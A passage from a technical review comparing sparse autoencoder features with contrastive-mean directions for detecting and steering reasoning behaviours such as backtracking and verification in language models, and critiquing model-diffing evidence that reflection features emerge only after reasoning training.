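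Mean-Chunk's feature exceeded its cutoff in 66% of the 100 cue-free passages about backtracking (95% confidence interval: about 56% to 75%). Both token-level features did so in less than 5%. Since up to 5% of ordinary documents also exceed the cutoff, the token-level features may not have detected backtracking at all without the cue words.

Ma's theory would predict this result for token-level SAEs, and the result suggests that the problem lies partly in how researchers train them. The model's activations contained something that distinguished backtracking even when its usual words were absent. Mean-Chunk had a feature for it, but the features chosen from the two token-level dictionaries missed it.

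The results over all five relations are more modest. The score is the average of two shares: cue-free passages detected and cue-only passages correctly rejected. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, while the versions of Joint-Chunk with a heavier weight on predicting the neighbour scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would reject every cue-only passage and detect no cue-free ones. These versions of Joint-Chunk clearly beat that baseline but are far from reliable.

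Temporal's low score of 25.9% means its features were active on at least 48% of the cue-only passages, even if they detected none of the cue-free ones. They were responding to words in text where the relation was absent. Yet Temporal had the best results on the original passages, so a test without rewritten text would have ranked it first.

### How fair is the cue-free test?

The rewriting put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage. To make the cue-free passages, DeepSeek removed the words that had most strongly activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and it put such words into the cue-only passages. It did not do this for the chunk-level features, so if Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature relied on words such as "blocked" or "instead", some of them could have remained in the cue-free passages. The researchers acknowledge that they built the test around the baselines' trigger words,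 but argue that people searching for reasoning need to find examples without obvious cues.

Part of the difference could also come from scoring. A token-level feature can exceed its cutoff at any token in the passage, while a chunk-level feature has only a few chances. To check this, the researchers averaged the token-level features' activations within 128-token chunks and set new cutoffs. For backtracking, BatchTopK's rejection rate for cue-only passages then rose by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate for the original passages fell by 31 points. Temporal's results changed by no more than five points. Averaging after the SAE has encoded each token therefore doesn't give the same benefit as averaging before encoding, as Mean-Chunk does.

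Each dictionary was also limited to one feature per relation. A token-level SAE might split backtracking across several features, such as one for blocked routes and another for failed experiments. Together, these might detect many of the cue-free passages that any single feature would miss.

For reflection features, the largest limitation of *Beyond Token Scale* is its material. The study uses a base model without reasoning training, which only reads the passages. Backtracking in these passages means that someone changes a plan after meeting an obstacle or learning something new. A feature that activates on a passage about a traveller turning back at a closed road may not activate when R1 drops a half-written formula in the seating problem, and the study includes no reasoning traces to test this on.

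## Do autoencoder features steer better than contrastive-mean directions?

A feature that tracks only the typical words of reflection could still be useful for controlling a model. But researchers can also get a steering direction without an SAE, by taking the model's average activation where it backtracks and subtracting its average activation elsewhere. For steering, an SAE is worth the extra work only if its features control the behaviour better than this contrastive-mean direction.

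In the most direct comparison on reasoning-trained models, Fang and colleagues found that SAE features steered better on average than contrastive-mean directions. But the two nearly tied in half the backtracking tests, and the researchers chose the features through a search that they don't report doing for the directions.

### Building a direction for backtracking

Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, such as spatial reasoning and probability, and collected responses of up to 1,000 tokens from distilled R1 models. GPT-4o then split each response into stretches and gave each one of six labels, including deduction, uncertainty and backtracking. For example, in a response to a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, GPT-4o labelled a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" as backtracking.

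From each labelled stretch, the researchers took up to ten tokens, along with the token just before the stretch, where the model is about to change course. They averaged the activations within each stretch, then over all the traces that contain backtracking, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset:

u = x̄(backtracking) − x̄(all)

Subtracting the overall average gives nearly the same direction as subtracting the average on text without backtracking. If backtracking makes up a share p of the tokens, and every token counts equally, then x̄(all) = p · x̄(backtracking) + (1 − p) · x̄(other), so

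u = (1 − p) · [x̄(backtracking) − x̄(other)]

The result is shorter but points in the same direction. Its length doesn't matter because Venhoff and colleagues rescale u to match the average activation in its layer.

They computed u for every layer and used gradients to estimate how much adding it just before a labelled stretch would change the model's next-token probabilities. They chose the layer with the largest effect, but skipped early layers where the directions resembled the embeddings of particular tokens. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 17 in the 1.5B Qwen version and layer 29 in the 14B Qwen version. On 50 new tasks, the models backtracked more when the direction was added and less when it was subtracted.

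The method depends on accurate labels, and Venhoff and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that wasn't there. Random errors do little harm. If a tenth of the stretches labelled as backtracking were ordinary text, the difference between the means would be a tenth shorter, and rescaling would restore its length. Systematic errors are worse because they change the direction itself. If GPT-4o labelled too many sentences as backtracking just because they begin with "Wait", the direction would shift towards that word.

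Even with perfect labels, "Wait" and the token before it make up about a fifth of the average for a typical stretch, so a contrastive-mean direction can track a cue word just as an SAE feature can. The way researchers measure success may hide this problem. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) also uses a difference of averages, and measures backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". The paper reports that this measure agrees acceptably with GPT-4o and human judges, but a direction that only made those two words more likely would also score well.

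### How the two methods are related

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of feature directions, a fixed bias and an error:

x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b_dec + e

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i (column i of W_dec), and e is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Averaging this over text with the behaviour (+) and text without it (−), then subtracting, gives

x̄₊ − x̄₋ = Σ (f̄ᵢ₊ − f̄ᵢ₋) dᵢ + (ē₊ − ē₋)

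Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the bias. Apart from the error term, the contrastive-mean direction is therefore a sum of the SAE directions dᵢ, each weighted by the difference in that feature's average activation between the two sets of examples. Steering with one feature uses a single dᵢ and drops everything else.

Suppose only three features differ between the two sets of text, and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The differences are 2 for reflection, 1 for restating the problem and 0.5 for formatting. The contrastive mean then has length √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.29. The table shows what each method adds to the residual stream when both vectors have length 10:

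| Feature | Difference in average activation | Contrastive mean adds | Reflection feature adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 2 | 8.7 | 10 |
| Restating the problem | 1 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Formatting | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 |

Dropping the last two components helps if they are by-products of the labelled text. For example, if many of the labelled sentences happened to repeat part of the question, steering with the contrastive mean would make the model restate the problem more often without checking anything. The unwanted components also use up some of the steering strength that can be applied before the model's text breaks down.

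But dropping them loses useful information if restating the problem is part of how the model checks its work. In the robe problem, much of R1's check is rereading the phrase "half that much". Amplifying the reflection feature alone might make the model announce a check without rereading the question.

A single feature also loses signal when the SAE has split reflection into several features. If four features each respond to a different way of phrasing a check, and each differs by 1, their sum has length 2 and each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with it. A hundred features that each differ by only 0.2 also add up to a vector of length 2, the same length as the reflection component in the table, but none of them would look important on its own.

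SAE features also miss any part of reflection that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is left in the error term. The contrastive mean keeps that part.

The weights in the sum reflect when features are active, not how they affect the output. Arad and colleagues found that a feature can detect a word without making the model more likely to output it. The contrastive mean could therefore give a large weight to a feature with no useful effect and very little weight to one that would steer well. Searching the dictionary by effect can find the feature that steers well.

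### The direct test on reasoning strategies

Fang and colleagues searched in this way, first filtering features by the words they promote and then testing the remaining ones by steering. They compared the winners with vector steering, their name for Venhoff and colleagues' method. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which the strategy became more frequent, first with the contrastive-mean direction and then with the SAE feature:

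| Strategy | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, AIME | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 69, 88 | 74, 92 | 77, 94 | 89, 94 |
| Procedural planning | 82, 86 | 85, 92 | 90, 90 | 89, 95 |
| Backtracking | 67, 69 | 55, 78 | 61, 78 | 80, 81 |
| Multi-perspective verification | 48, 76 | 51, 70 | 52, 93 | 55, 82 |
| Hypothesis reasoning | 34, 41 | 52, 65 | 51, 70 | 72, 89 |

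The contrastive-mean direction averaged 62% on AIME and 72% on GPQA, while the SAE feature averaged 76% and 87%. The SAE feature never did worse. Without GPT-4o among the judges, the gaps were still 14 points on AIME and 13 on GPQA. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, the averages for Qwen3-8B were 72% with the contrastive-mean direction and 84% with the SAE feature.

The feature's advantage averages 29 points for verification and 11 for the other four strategies. For backtracking, the feature was well ahead on AIME with Qwen and on GPQA with Llama, but the other two tests were near ties. With 200 responses per test, the margin of error on each score is about 7 points, so differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance.

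Verification may be hard to steer with a contrastive-mean direction because its definition covers both solving the problem by another method and trying specific cases. A mean over examples of both could point between them and produce neither reliably. The search for an autoencoder feature only had to find one that produced one of these activities, since the judges would count either.

Fang and colleagues also included vector steering in their test on correcting wrong answers:

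| Model | Benchmark | Wrong responses | "Wait" alone | Contrastive mean | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 495 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 163 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPQA | 878 | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 141 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 73 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 641 | 5% | 8% | 12% |

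The features corrected more answers in all six cases, by 5 points on average. The 95% confidence intervals for the two steering methods are clearly separate only for the Llama model on MATH-500, where the features corrected about 163 responses and the contrastive mean about 109. Even those intervals may be too narrow, because the model answered each problem eight times and many of the wrong responses are attempts at the same problem. On AIME 2025, for example, all 163 wrong responses come from at most 30 problems.

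### Did both methods get the same tuning?

Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred candidate features for each model on validation responses and used the best performers in this comparison. The test responses were new, so the search did find directions that work, and their advantage isn't an artefact of overfitting. However, the researchers report no similar search for the contrastive-mean directions.

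They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, but they don't report the strength used for vector steering or how they chose it. A direction applied slightly too weakly would rarely change the strategy, and one applied too strongly would produce repetitive text that the judges might not count.

The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. The SAE features were in the last layer, but Fang and colleagues don't report which layer they used for vector steering. Venhoff and colleagues had found layer 12 best for backtracking in the same Llama model. If Fang and colleagues used layer 12, any difference in results could be partly due to the layer rather than the method. If they used the last layer, they tested the contrastive mean far from the layer where it had worked best.

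In the correction test, a network also chose among the features. The researchers trained it on about 4,900 problems, using records of which features turned wrong answers into right ones. They describe this network only for SAE features, so some of the 11-point gain on MATH-500 could come from better choices of strategy rather than better directions.

A fairer test would build contrastive-mean directions from several layers, token windows and label sets, tune the strength of each on the same validation responses, and keep the best. If SAE features still steered better, the advantage could be attributed to the dictionary itself. The published results support only the conclusion that an SAE feature selected by search and tuned usually beats a contrastive-mean direction with no reported tuning.

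### A closer match on a different task

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, made a more closely matched comparison of the two methods. They tried to make models reason step by step when the prompt asked for a direct answer. For the contrastive mean, they subtracted the average activation under the direct prompt from the average under a prompt that asked for reasoning. For the SAE, they ranked features by the same kind of difference in average activation, tested the top ones individually, and kept one to ten per model.

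In terms of the algebra above, the second method keeps a few of the terms whose sum is the first. Both vectors acted in the same layer and only at the first generated token, and the researchers tuned both strengths on validation data. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems and on a logical deduction task from BIG-Bench Hard:

| Model | Test | No steering | Contrastive mean | SAE features |
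|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 24.5% | 68.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Deduction | 50.8% | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 34.5% | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Deduction | 83.2% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 8.4% | 16.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | Deduction | 59.6% | 59.6% | 65.6% |

SAE features steered better than contrastive-mean directions in every comparison, and by a wide margin on GSM8K for Qwen and Gemma. Leaving out part of the difference between the two prompts seems to help here. The prompts differ in length, wording and requested answer format, and a difference of averages includes all of that. The contrastive mean also transferred poorly to deduction, where the Llama model wrote three tokens per answer, the same as without steering, compared with 53 when steered with the SAE feature.

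The features still had one advantage, since He and colleagues chose them by their effect on training problems. They may also have tuned the contrastive mean too coarsely. The best strength they found for it was 10 in all three models, and at that strength it did not change the length of Qwen's answers.

Starting to reason is also a simpler target than backtracking. In the Llama model, steering changed the most likely first token from a number or symbol to "Let", which leads naturally into a worked solution. A single push at the start can't trigger backtracking 2,000 tokens later. He et al. raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 36.8% to 74.8% with SAE features, but they didn't try a contrastive mean on that model.

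### RISE against SEAL and TIP

Zhang and colleagues argue that contrastive means work well for sentiment, because happy and sad texts are easy to separate, but are poorly suited to reasoning behaviours, which overlap and are hard to label at scale. Venhoff and colleagues' directions for uncertainty and backtracking had a moderate positive cosine similarity, which gives some support to the claim that these behaviours overlap.

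The RISE paper compares its method with two earlier ones on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. SEAL steers along the difference between the average activations for different kinds of reasoning step. TIP lowers the logits of words that begin a new line of thought, without changing activations. RISE improved accuracy by up to 4.66 points and used 13.69% fewer tokens.

In this comparison, RISE used its three confidence vectors, not the reflection vector, and reweighted them for each problem at test time, whereas SEAL uses one fixed direction for all problems. The gain could come from adapting to each problem, and the same procedure might work as well with three contrastive-mean directions, or even three random ones. Without a test of those alternatives, the result is only weak evidence that the SAE's directions are better.

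### Why SAEs first lost, then recovered, on AxBench

Early evidence on steering in general was much less favourable to SAEs. AxBench (2025) compared them with simple baselines, including difference in means, on a wide range of concepts. The baselines outperformed SAEs, and prompting performed best.

Part of the explanation is how AxBench scores a response. A language model rates the target concept, fluency and instruction following from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

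score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/fluency + 1/instruction)

A response with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but one with 0, 2 and 2 scores 0. A feature with the wrong label therefore scores 0, even if it strongly steers the model towards something else. AxBench used Neuronpedia's automatically written labels.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs after removing rare tags and features with very low output scores. They also tuned the steering strength for each pair, whereas AxBench had used one value for all features.

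With these changes, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but still trailed prompting. Randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia's labels did about as poorly as AxBench had reported. Filtering by output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement probably came from better matches between features and labels and from the individual steering strengths.

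The LoRA score isn't directly comparable, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen took it from AxBench, which used other concepts. Prompting did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might also have scored higher with the tags. The 50 pairs are also limited to concepts for which the dictionary happened to have a good feature. Someone who wants to control backtracking can't switch to another concept if the dictionary represents backtracking badly.

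The results of AxBench and its successor are therefore more compatible than their titles suggest. Carefully matched features can steer well, even though arbitrary ones with automatic labels steer poorly. Fang and colleagues' results on reasoning fit this, since they too selected features carefully and tuned each one. But neither AxBench nor Jørgensen and Hansen tested reasoning behaviours, and steering a short answer towards a topic such as baseball is a poor guide to steering how a model checks its work.

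### Taking the difference inside the dictionary

The choice between one feature and the full difference is not all or nothing. A hybrid method computes the average activation of every SAE feature on both kinds of text, subtracts, discards some features, and turns the rest back into one steering vector:

v = Σ (f̄ᵢ₊ − f̄ᵢ₋) dᵢ, summed over the features kept

Keeping every feature gives the contrastive mean without the error term, and keeping only one gives ordinary feature steering. In the earlier example, keeping the reflection and restating features but dropping the formatting feature gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the reflection direction, compared with 0.87 for the full difference and 1 for the reflection feature alone.

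*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a hybrid of this kind as a baseline for steering robot-control models. It trains a separate Top-K SAE for each task and excludes the task if the SAE explains less than 80% of the variance in held-out activations. It then keeps all features that pass two filters, one for rarity and one for activity in both classes, rather than only the few with the largest differences.

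For language models, Liu and colleagues compared a hybrid with the ordinary contrastive mean in August 2026. Their simplest version keeps the features whose average activation differs most. The table gives its success rates, along with those of an extended version called NIFS:

| Model | Task | Contrastive mean | Hybrid | Hybrid with NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Knowledge conflicts | 63.6% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
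| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment | 45.0% | 59.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Detoxification | 67.9% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Knowledge conflicts | 60.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sentiment | 42.5% | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Detoxification | 70.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

The hybrid did better in five of the six comparisons, so discarding features usually helped. But these vectors still combine many features. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. If reflection is also spread across many features, steering with only one misses much of the possible effect.

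NIFS addresses feature splitting. It goes down the ranking, and each time it accepts a feature, it also adds the features with the most similar directions, even if they rank much lower. It multiplies each added feature's weight by its cosine similarity to the closest accepted feature. The gains in the table range from almost nothing to 4.5 points. NIFS could suit reflection if an SAE has separate but similar features for different ways of phrasing a check.

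A method from November 2026 drops the difference of averages. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, records how often each feature is active on two sets of text, not how strongly. The distance between the sets for feature i is

jᵢ = H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where p and q are the shares of cases in which the feature is active in each set, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. With entropy in bits, a feature that is active in 50% of one set and 10% of the other has a distance of 0.15. The method adds features one at a time, choosing the one that should bring the model's activity closest to the target text, and readjusts the weights of those already chosen. It rejects any feature that would push the model too far from ordinary text.

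Morise used this method to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B ask particular types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. It beat an earlier SAE method for most types. In a separate safety test, six of the ten most influential features had no direct connection to harmful content or refusal, and were active on phrases such as "It's important". Someone choosing features by their apparent meaning would probably have left those six out.

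Morise compared the method with prompting and other SAE methods, but not with a contrastive mean of the raw activations. Neither Morise nor Liu and colleagues tested reasoning traces.

A hybrid of the two methods could help show why Fang and colleagues' features steered better. Researchers could compute the contrastive mean for backtracking in a layer with a public SAE, then use the SAE to split it into feature terms and an error term. They could then steer with the largest feature term, the largest ten, the largest hundred, all of them, and the error term alone. If the layer, labels and method of tuning strength stayed the same, any difference in steering would come from the terms each vector leaves out.

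### Labels or a dictionary?

Contrastive-mean directions take far less data and work to set up than autoencoder features. Venhoff and colleagues' 500 traces contain at most 500,000 tokens for each model, and GPT-4o applied all six labels in one pass. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE on about a billion tokens. Fang and colleagues' search then added millions of tokens of steered text, and someone had to read traces for three or four hours to find the keywords.

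Steering with SAE features still requires labels. Fang and colleagues needed GPT-4o to judge thousands of steered continuations, and Zhang and colleagues needed GPT-5 to identify the reflection columns. But a mistaken label alters a contrastive-mean direction itself, while with an SAE it can only lead researchers to pick the wrong feature, because the features themselves were learned without labels.

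The work of training an SAE is also easier to share, because anyone can reuse a public SAE for behaviours that its makers never considered. Researchers can also use it to find behaviours that nobody thought to label, as with the confidence vectors. A contrastive mean requires labelled examples of each new behaviour.

Once researchers have a direction, the two methods take about the same time to run, because both add one vector to the residual stream. On 100 GPQA questions with Qwen3-8B, contrastive-mean steering increased the running time by 7.3% and SAE steering by 8.5%. For a model with no public SAE, a contrastive mean is the natural first choice for backtracking. The case for training an SAE is stronger for verification, where the contrastive mean succeeded only about 50% of the time.

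## Are reflection features absent before reasoning training?

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the 46 features they checked by hand are "absent in base models" and emerge only with reasoning training. If so, the features are unlikely to be simple word detectors. "Wait" and "alternatively" appeared many times in the training text of ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, so it should already have features that detect those words, but a feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could still be new.

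### Following one dictionary through training

The conclusion relies on stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They trained an SAE on a base model, then continued its training after changing the model, the text, or both in turn. Changing one at a time helps separate the effects of the new model and the new text.

Galichin and colleagues took two routes from base Llama and web text to the distilled model and reasoning traces, one changing the model first and the other the text. Each step used 30% of the tokens needed to train an SAE from scratch. A feature counts as present if it has a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

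| Model | Text | 46 hand-checked features | Top 200 by ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Web | 0% | 6% |
| Distilled | Web | 0% | 9% |
| Base | Traces | 4% | 17% |
| Distilled (text changed first) | Traces | 60% | 78% |
| Distilled (model changed first) | Traces | 51% | 73% |

The low figures in the first two rows are unsurprising, because an SAE trained on web text is unlikely to learn reflection features. The third row is the most informative, because there the base model processed reasoning traces and still only about two of the 46 features appeared. One round of training on traces with the distilled model produced about half of them.

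That SAE had also trained for longer, because it had an earlier round of training on web text. A second round with the base model and traces would show how much the extra training matters.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions and ignores their lengths. Suppose the reflection feature points along (1, 0), and two base-model SAEs each contain one candidate for it:

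| Candidate | Cosine similarity | Angle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 37° | Present |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 53° | Absent |

The second candidate counts as absent, but steering along it would still move the activation 60% as far along the reflection feature as steering with the feature itself. Such a resemblance is very unlikely to be chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the closest of 65,536 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07. The percentages in the table don't distinguish a feature whose best match has a cosine similarity of 0.07 from one whose best match has a similarity of 0.65.

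The threshold can also miss a feature that the base dictionary expresses as a combination. If a reflection direction is an equal mix of three base features at right angles to each other, its cosine similarity with each is 0.58. The test would classify it as absent even though the three features together reproduce it exactly.

Bricken and colleagues instead compared each feature with its own earlier version, and treated a similarity below 0.7 as a sign that the feature had changed. That is a reasonable way to shortlist features for inspection, but a model doesn't necessarily lack every feature that scores below 0.7.

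### From "not found" to "absent"

Reasoning training may also rotate a direction without changing what it does. If the reflection direction turned by 50° and the later layers adjusted to match, the model would behave as before, but the cosine similarity between the old and new directions would be 0.64. Bricken and colleagues warn that a whole representation can drift in this way, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed rotated features. A useful control would be to count how many ordinary features, such as those for punctuation or Python code, pass the same test at each stage.

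Even in the final stages, 40% to 49% of the 46 features did not appear, although these stages used the model in which the researchers had found them. Galichin and colleagues think this is probably because they continued training an existing SAE instead of training a new one.

Training a new SAE from scratch wouldn't guarantee matching features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the type that Galichin and colleagues used, were more consistent than Top-K SAEs.

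*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that features which don't recur individually across training runs can still reflect a small subspace that does, because each SAE divides it along different directions. This may be true of some of the missing features. Such unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text, so any of the 46 that detect particular phrases would be especially likely to disappear between runs.

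However, the ordinary miss rate can't explain the whole result. If the base model had all 46 features and the method found half of them, about 23 would have appeared in the third row, but only two did. This is good evidence that reasoning training changed something about these directions or how often the model uses them, but weaker evidence that the base model had nothing similar.

### Sorting features by length

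A crosscoder avoids the need to match separate dictionaries, because both models share one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. The lengths of a feature's two directions, one for each model, indicate which model uses it. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, sort features by

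R = ‖d_reasoning‖ / ‖d_base‖

N = R / (1 + R)

N is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, close to 1 if only the reasoning-trained model uses the feature, and close to 0 if only the base model does. If the direction has length 3 in the reasoning-trained model and 1 in the base model, R is 3 and N is 0.75, so the reasoning-trained model uses the feature more, but the base model uses it too.

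Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders on distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their base models, using equal amounts of reasoning traces and general text. Most features had an N near 0.5. The features with the highest N included some for self-reflection and for verifying a calculation.

Some features at the base end of the scale were also active on reasoning. Baek and Tegmark believe these features merely detect the word "wait", partly because they couldn't use the features to make the base model correct itself more often.

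They then tested whether features that lean towards the distilled model affect which words it produces. They set to zero the features that had N above 0.5 and were often active on "Wait", "Alternatively", "Therefore", "But" and similar words. The logits of these words fell substantially in the distilled model and hardly changed in the base model.

Part of that difference comes from the selection rule. If a feature has an activation of 4 and a length of 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the base model, deleting it removes a vector of length 12 from the distilled model and one of length 4 from the base model. Deleting features with N below 0.5 as well would show whether the base model has its own features for promoting these words. The experiment also measures only the logits of cue words, so it can't show that the deleted features supported reflection.

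Troitskii and colleagues used their attribution method to identify the 50 features that most promote the word "wait" and the 50 that most suppress it. Many features in both groups were shared between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. Some of the suppressing features were found only in the base model, but none of the promoting features were. The suppressing group also had more features found only in the reasoning model.

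"Shared" means only that the two directions have similar lengths. They may point different ways, and Troitskii and colleagues estimated the effect on "wait" only in the reasoning-trained model.

### Two errors that make shared features look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this sorting goes wrong. Both come from a training penalty equal to a feature's activation times the sum of its two lengths.

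The first error is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the reasoning-trained model and 0.2 in the base model, and the feature's activation is 1 whenever the concept is present. With a squared reconstruction error and a penalty weight of 0.5, the best decoder lengths are each 0.25 less than the true strengths, with a minimum of zero. That makes them 0.75 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the reasoning-trained model, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

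In the second error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with an activation of 4 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. Two separate features have the same total penalty, 4 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 8, so training does not favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with this penalty classified 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most of them failed further checks. The researchers saw similar effects in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no such penalty, largely avoided both errors.

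*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves parts of the dictionary for each model, but this may not be enough to isolate features unique to each model. According to Hu and colleagues, many features in the reserved parts still correspond to concepts the models share.

Baek and Tegmark used the penalty that causes these errors, as did Troitskii and colleagues. Both errors make shared features look exclusive to one model, so the two studies probably overstate how many features are new. The errors are less likely to explain the many shared features that Troitskii and colleagues found.

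To detect the errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-model direction explains the base model's activations. For feature j, they found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ − h_base‖²

and divided it by the multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Applying this to the 46 features on reasoning traces would test for their presence without requiring a second SAE to rediscover them, though a rotated direction could still score low.

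Even if the features are sorted correctly, a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature the model has newly learned from an old one that it now uses in different contexts, according to Minder and colleagues. They found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts.

### An old direction with a new use

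A contrastive-mean experiment suggests that something similar happens with backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues had base Llama-3.1-8B process traces from its distilled version. They averaged its layer-10 activations shortly before the traces backtrack and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect. The same calculation on the distilled model's activations gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the first, just above the threshold that Galichin and colleagues use.

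This is compatible with their finding if the base model already has the direction and reasoning training teaches later layers to act on it. As an invented example, suppose both models have a component of 3 along a direction u at layer 10. In the reasoning-trained model, a later layer takes the amount by which this component exceeds 2, multiplies it by 5, and writes the result along a new direction r. The base model has no such rule:

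| Model | Component along u, layer 10 | Component along r, layer 19 | Along r after adding 1 to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning-trained | 3 | 5 | 10 |

An SAE at layer 19, where Galichin and colleagues trained theirs, could find r only in the reasoning-trained model. Both models have u, but steering along it at layer 10 would also work only in the reasoning-trained model.

An SAE might miss u even at layer 10. Ward and colleagues found that their direction was present in activations across most contexts, not just around backtracking, and an SAE's sparsity penalty discourages dictionary entries that are active nearly everywhere.

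Hu and colleagues found a similar arrangement with their adapters, which capture only what reasoning training changed. They examined a point where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has just reached 70, the correct answer to an AIME problem, and is most likely to write "Wait" next. The adapter features that contributed most to this prediction promote hesitation words. They received input from very few other adapter features, none of which appeared to check the answer or express uncertainty. The rest of their input seemed to come mainly from representations that the base model already had.

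To test this, the researchers selected 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that are active at fixed positions in the prompt format. Together these make up about 2.5% of the adapter's features. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

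Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably makes the word rarer, so adding them back is a more informative test. Hu and colleagues replaced the distilled model's MLPs with the base model's, then added back only the selected features. This restored the full rate of "wait" and about three-quarters of the response length. The distilled model's attention layers stayed in place throughout, so these features may not be enough to produce the same behaviour in the original base model.

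A feature could be new to the reasoning-trained model and still do little more than trigger a cue word. Any real checking might happen in parts of the network that training barely changed, or might begin only after the word appears. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* proposes that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. A rule for when to use them would coordinate several behaviours over a whole trace, so it would be hard to express as individual features.

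The link between the two directions remains a hypothesis. Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models and couldn't determine what concept their direction represents. The direction was sometimes present when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes absent when it did. One could test the link directly by adding this direction at layer 10 of the distilled model and measuring which of the 46 features become more active at layer 19. If the reflection features became more active before the model wrote "wait", the direction would be one of their inputs.
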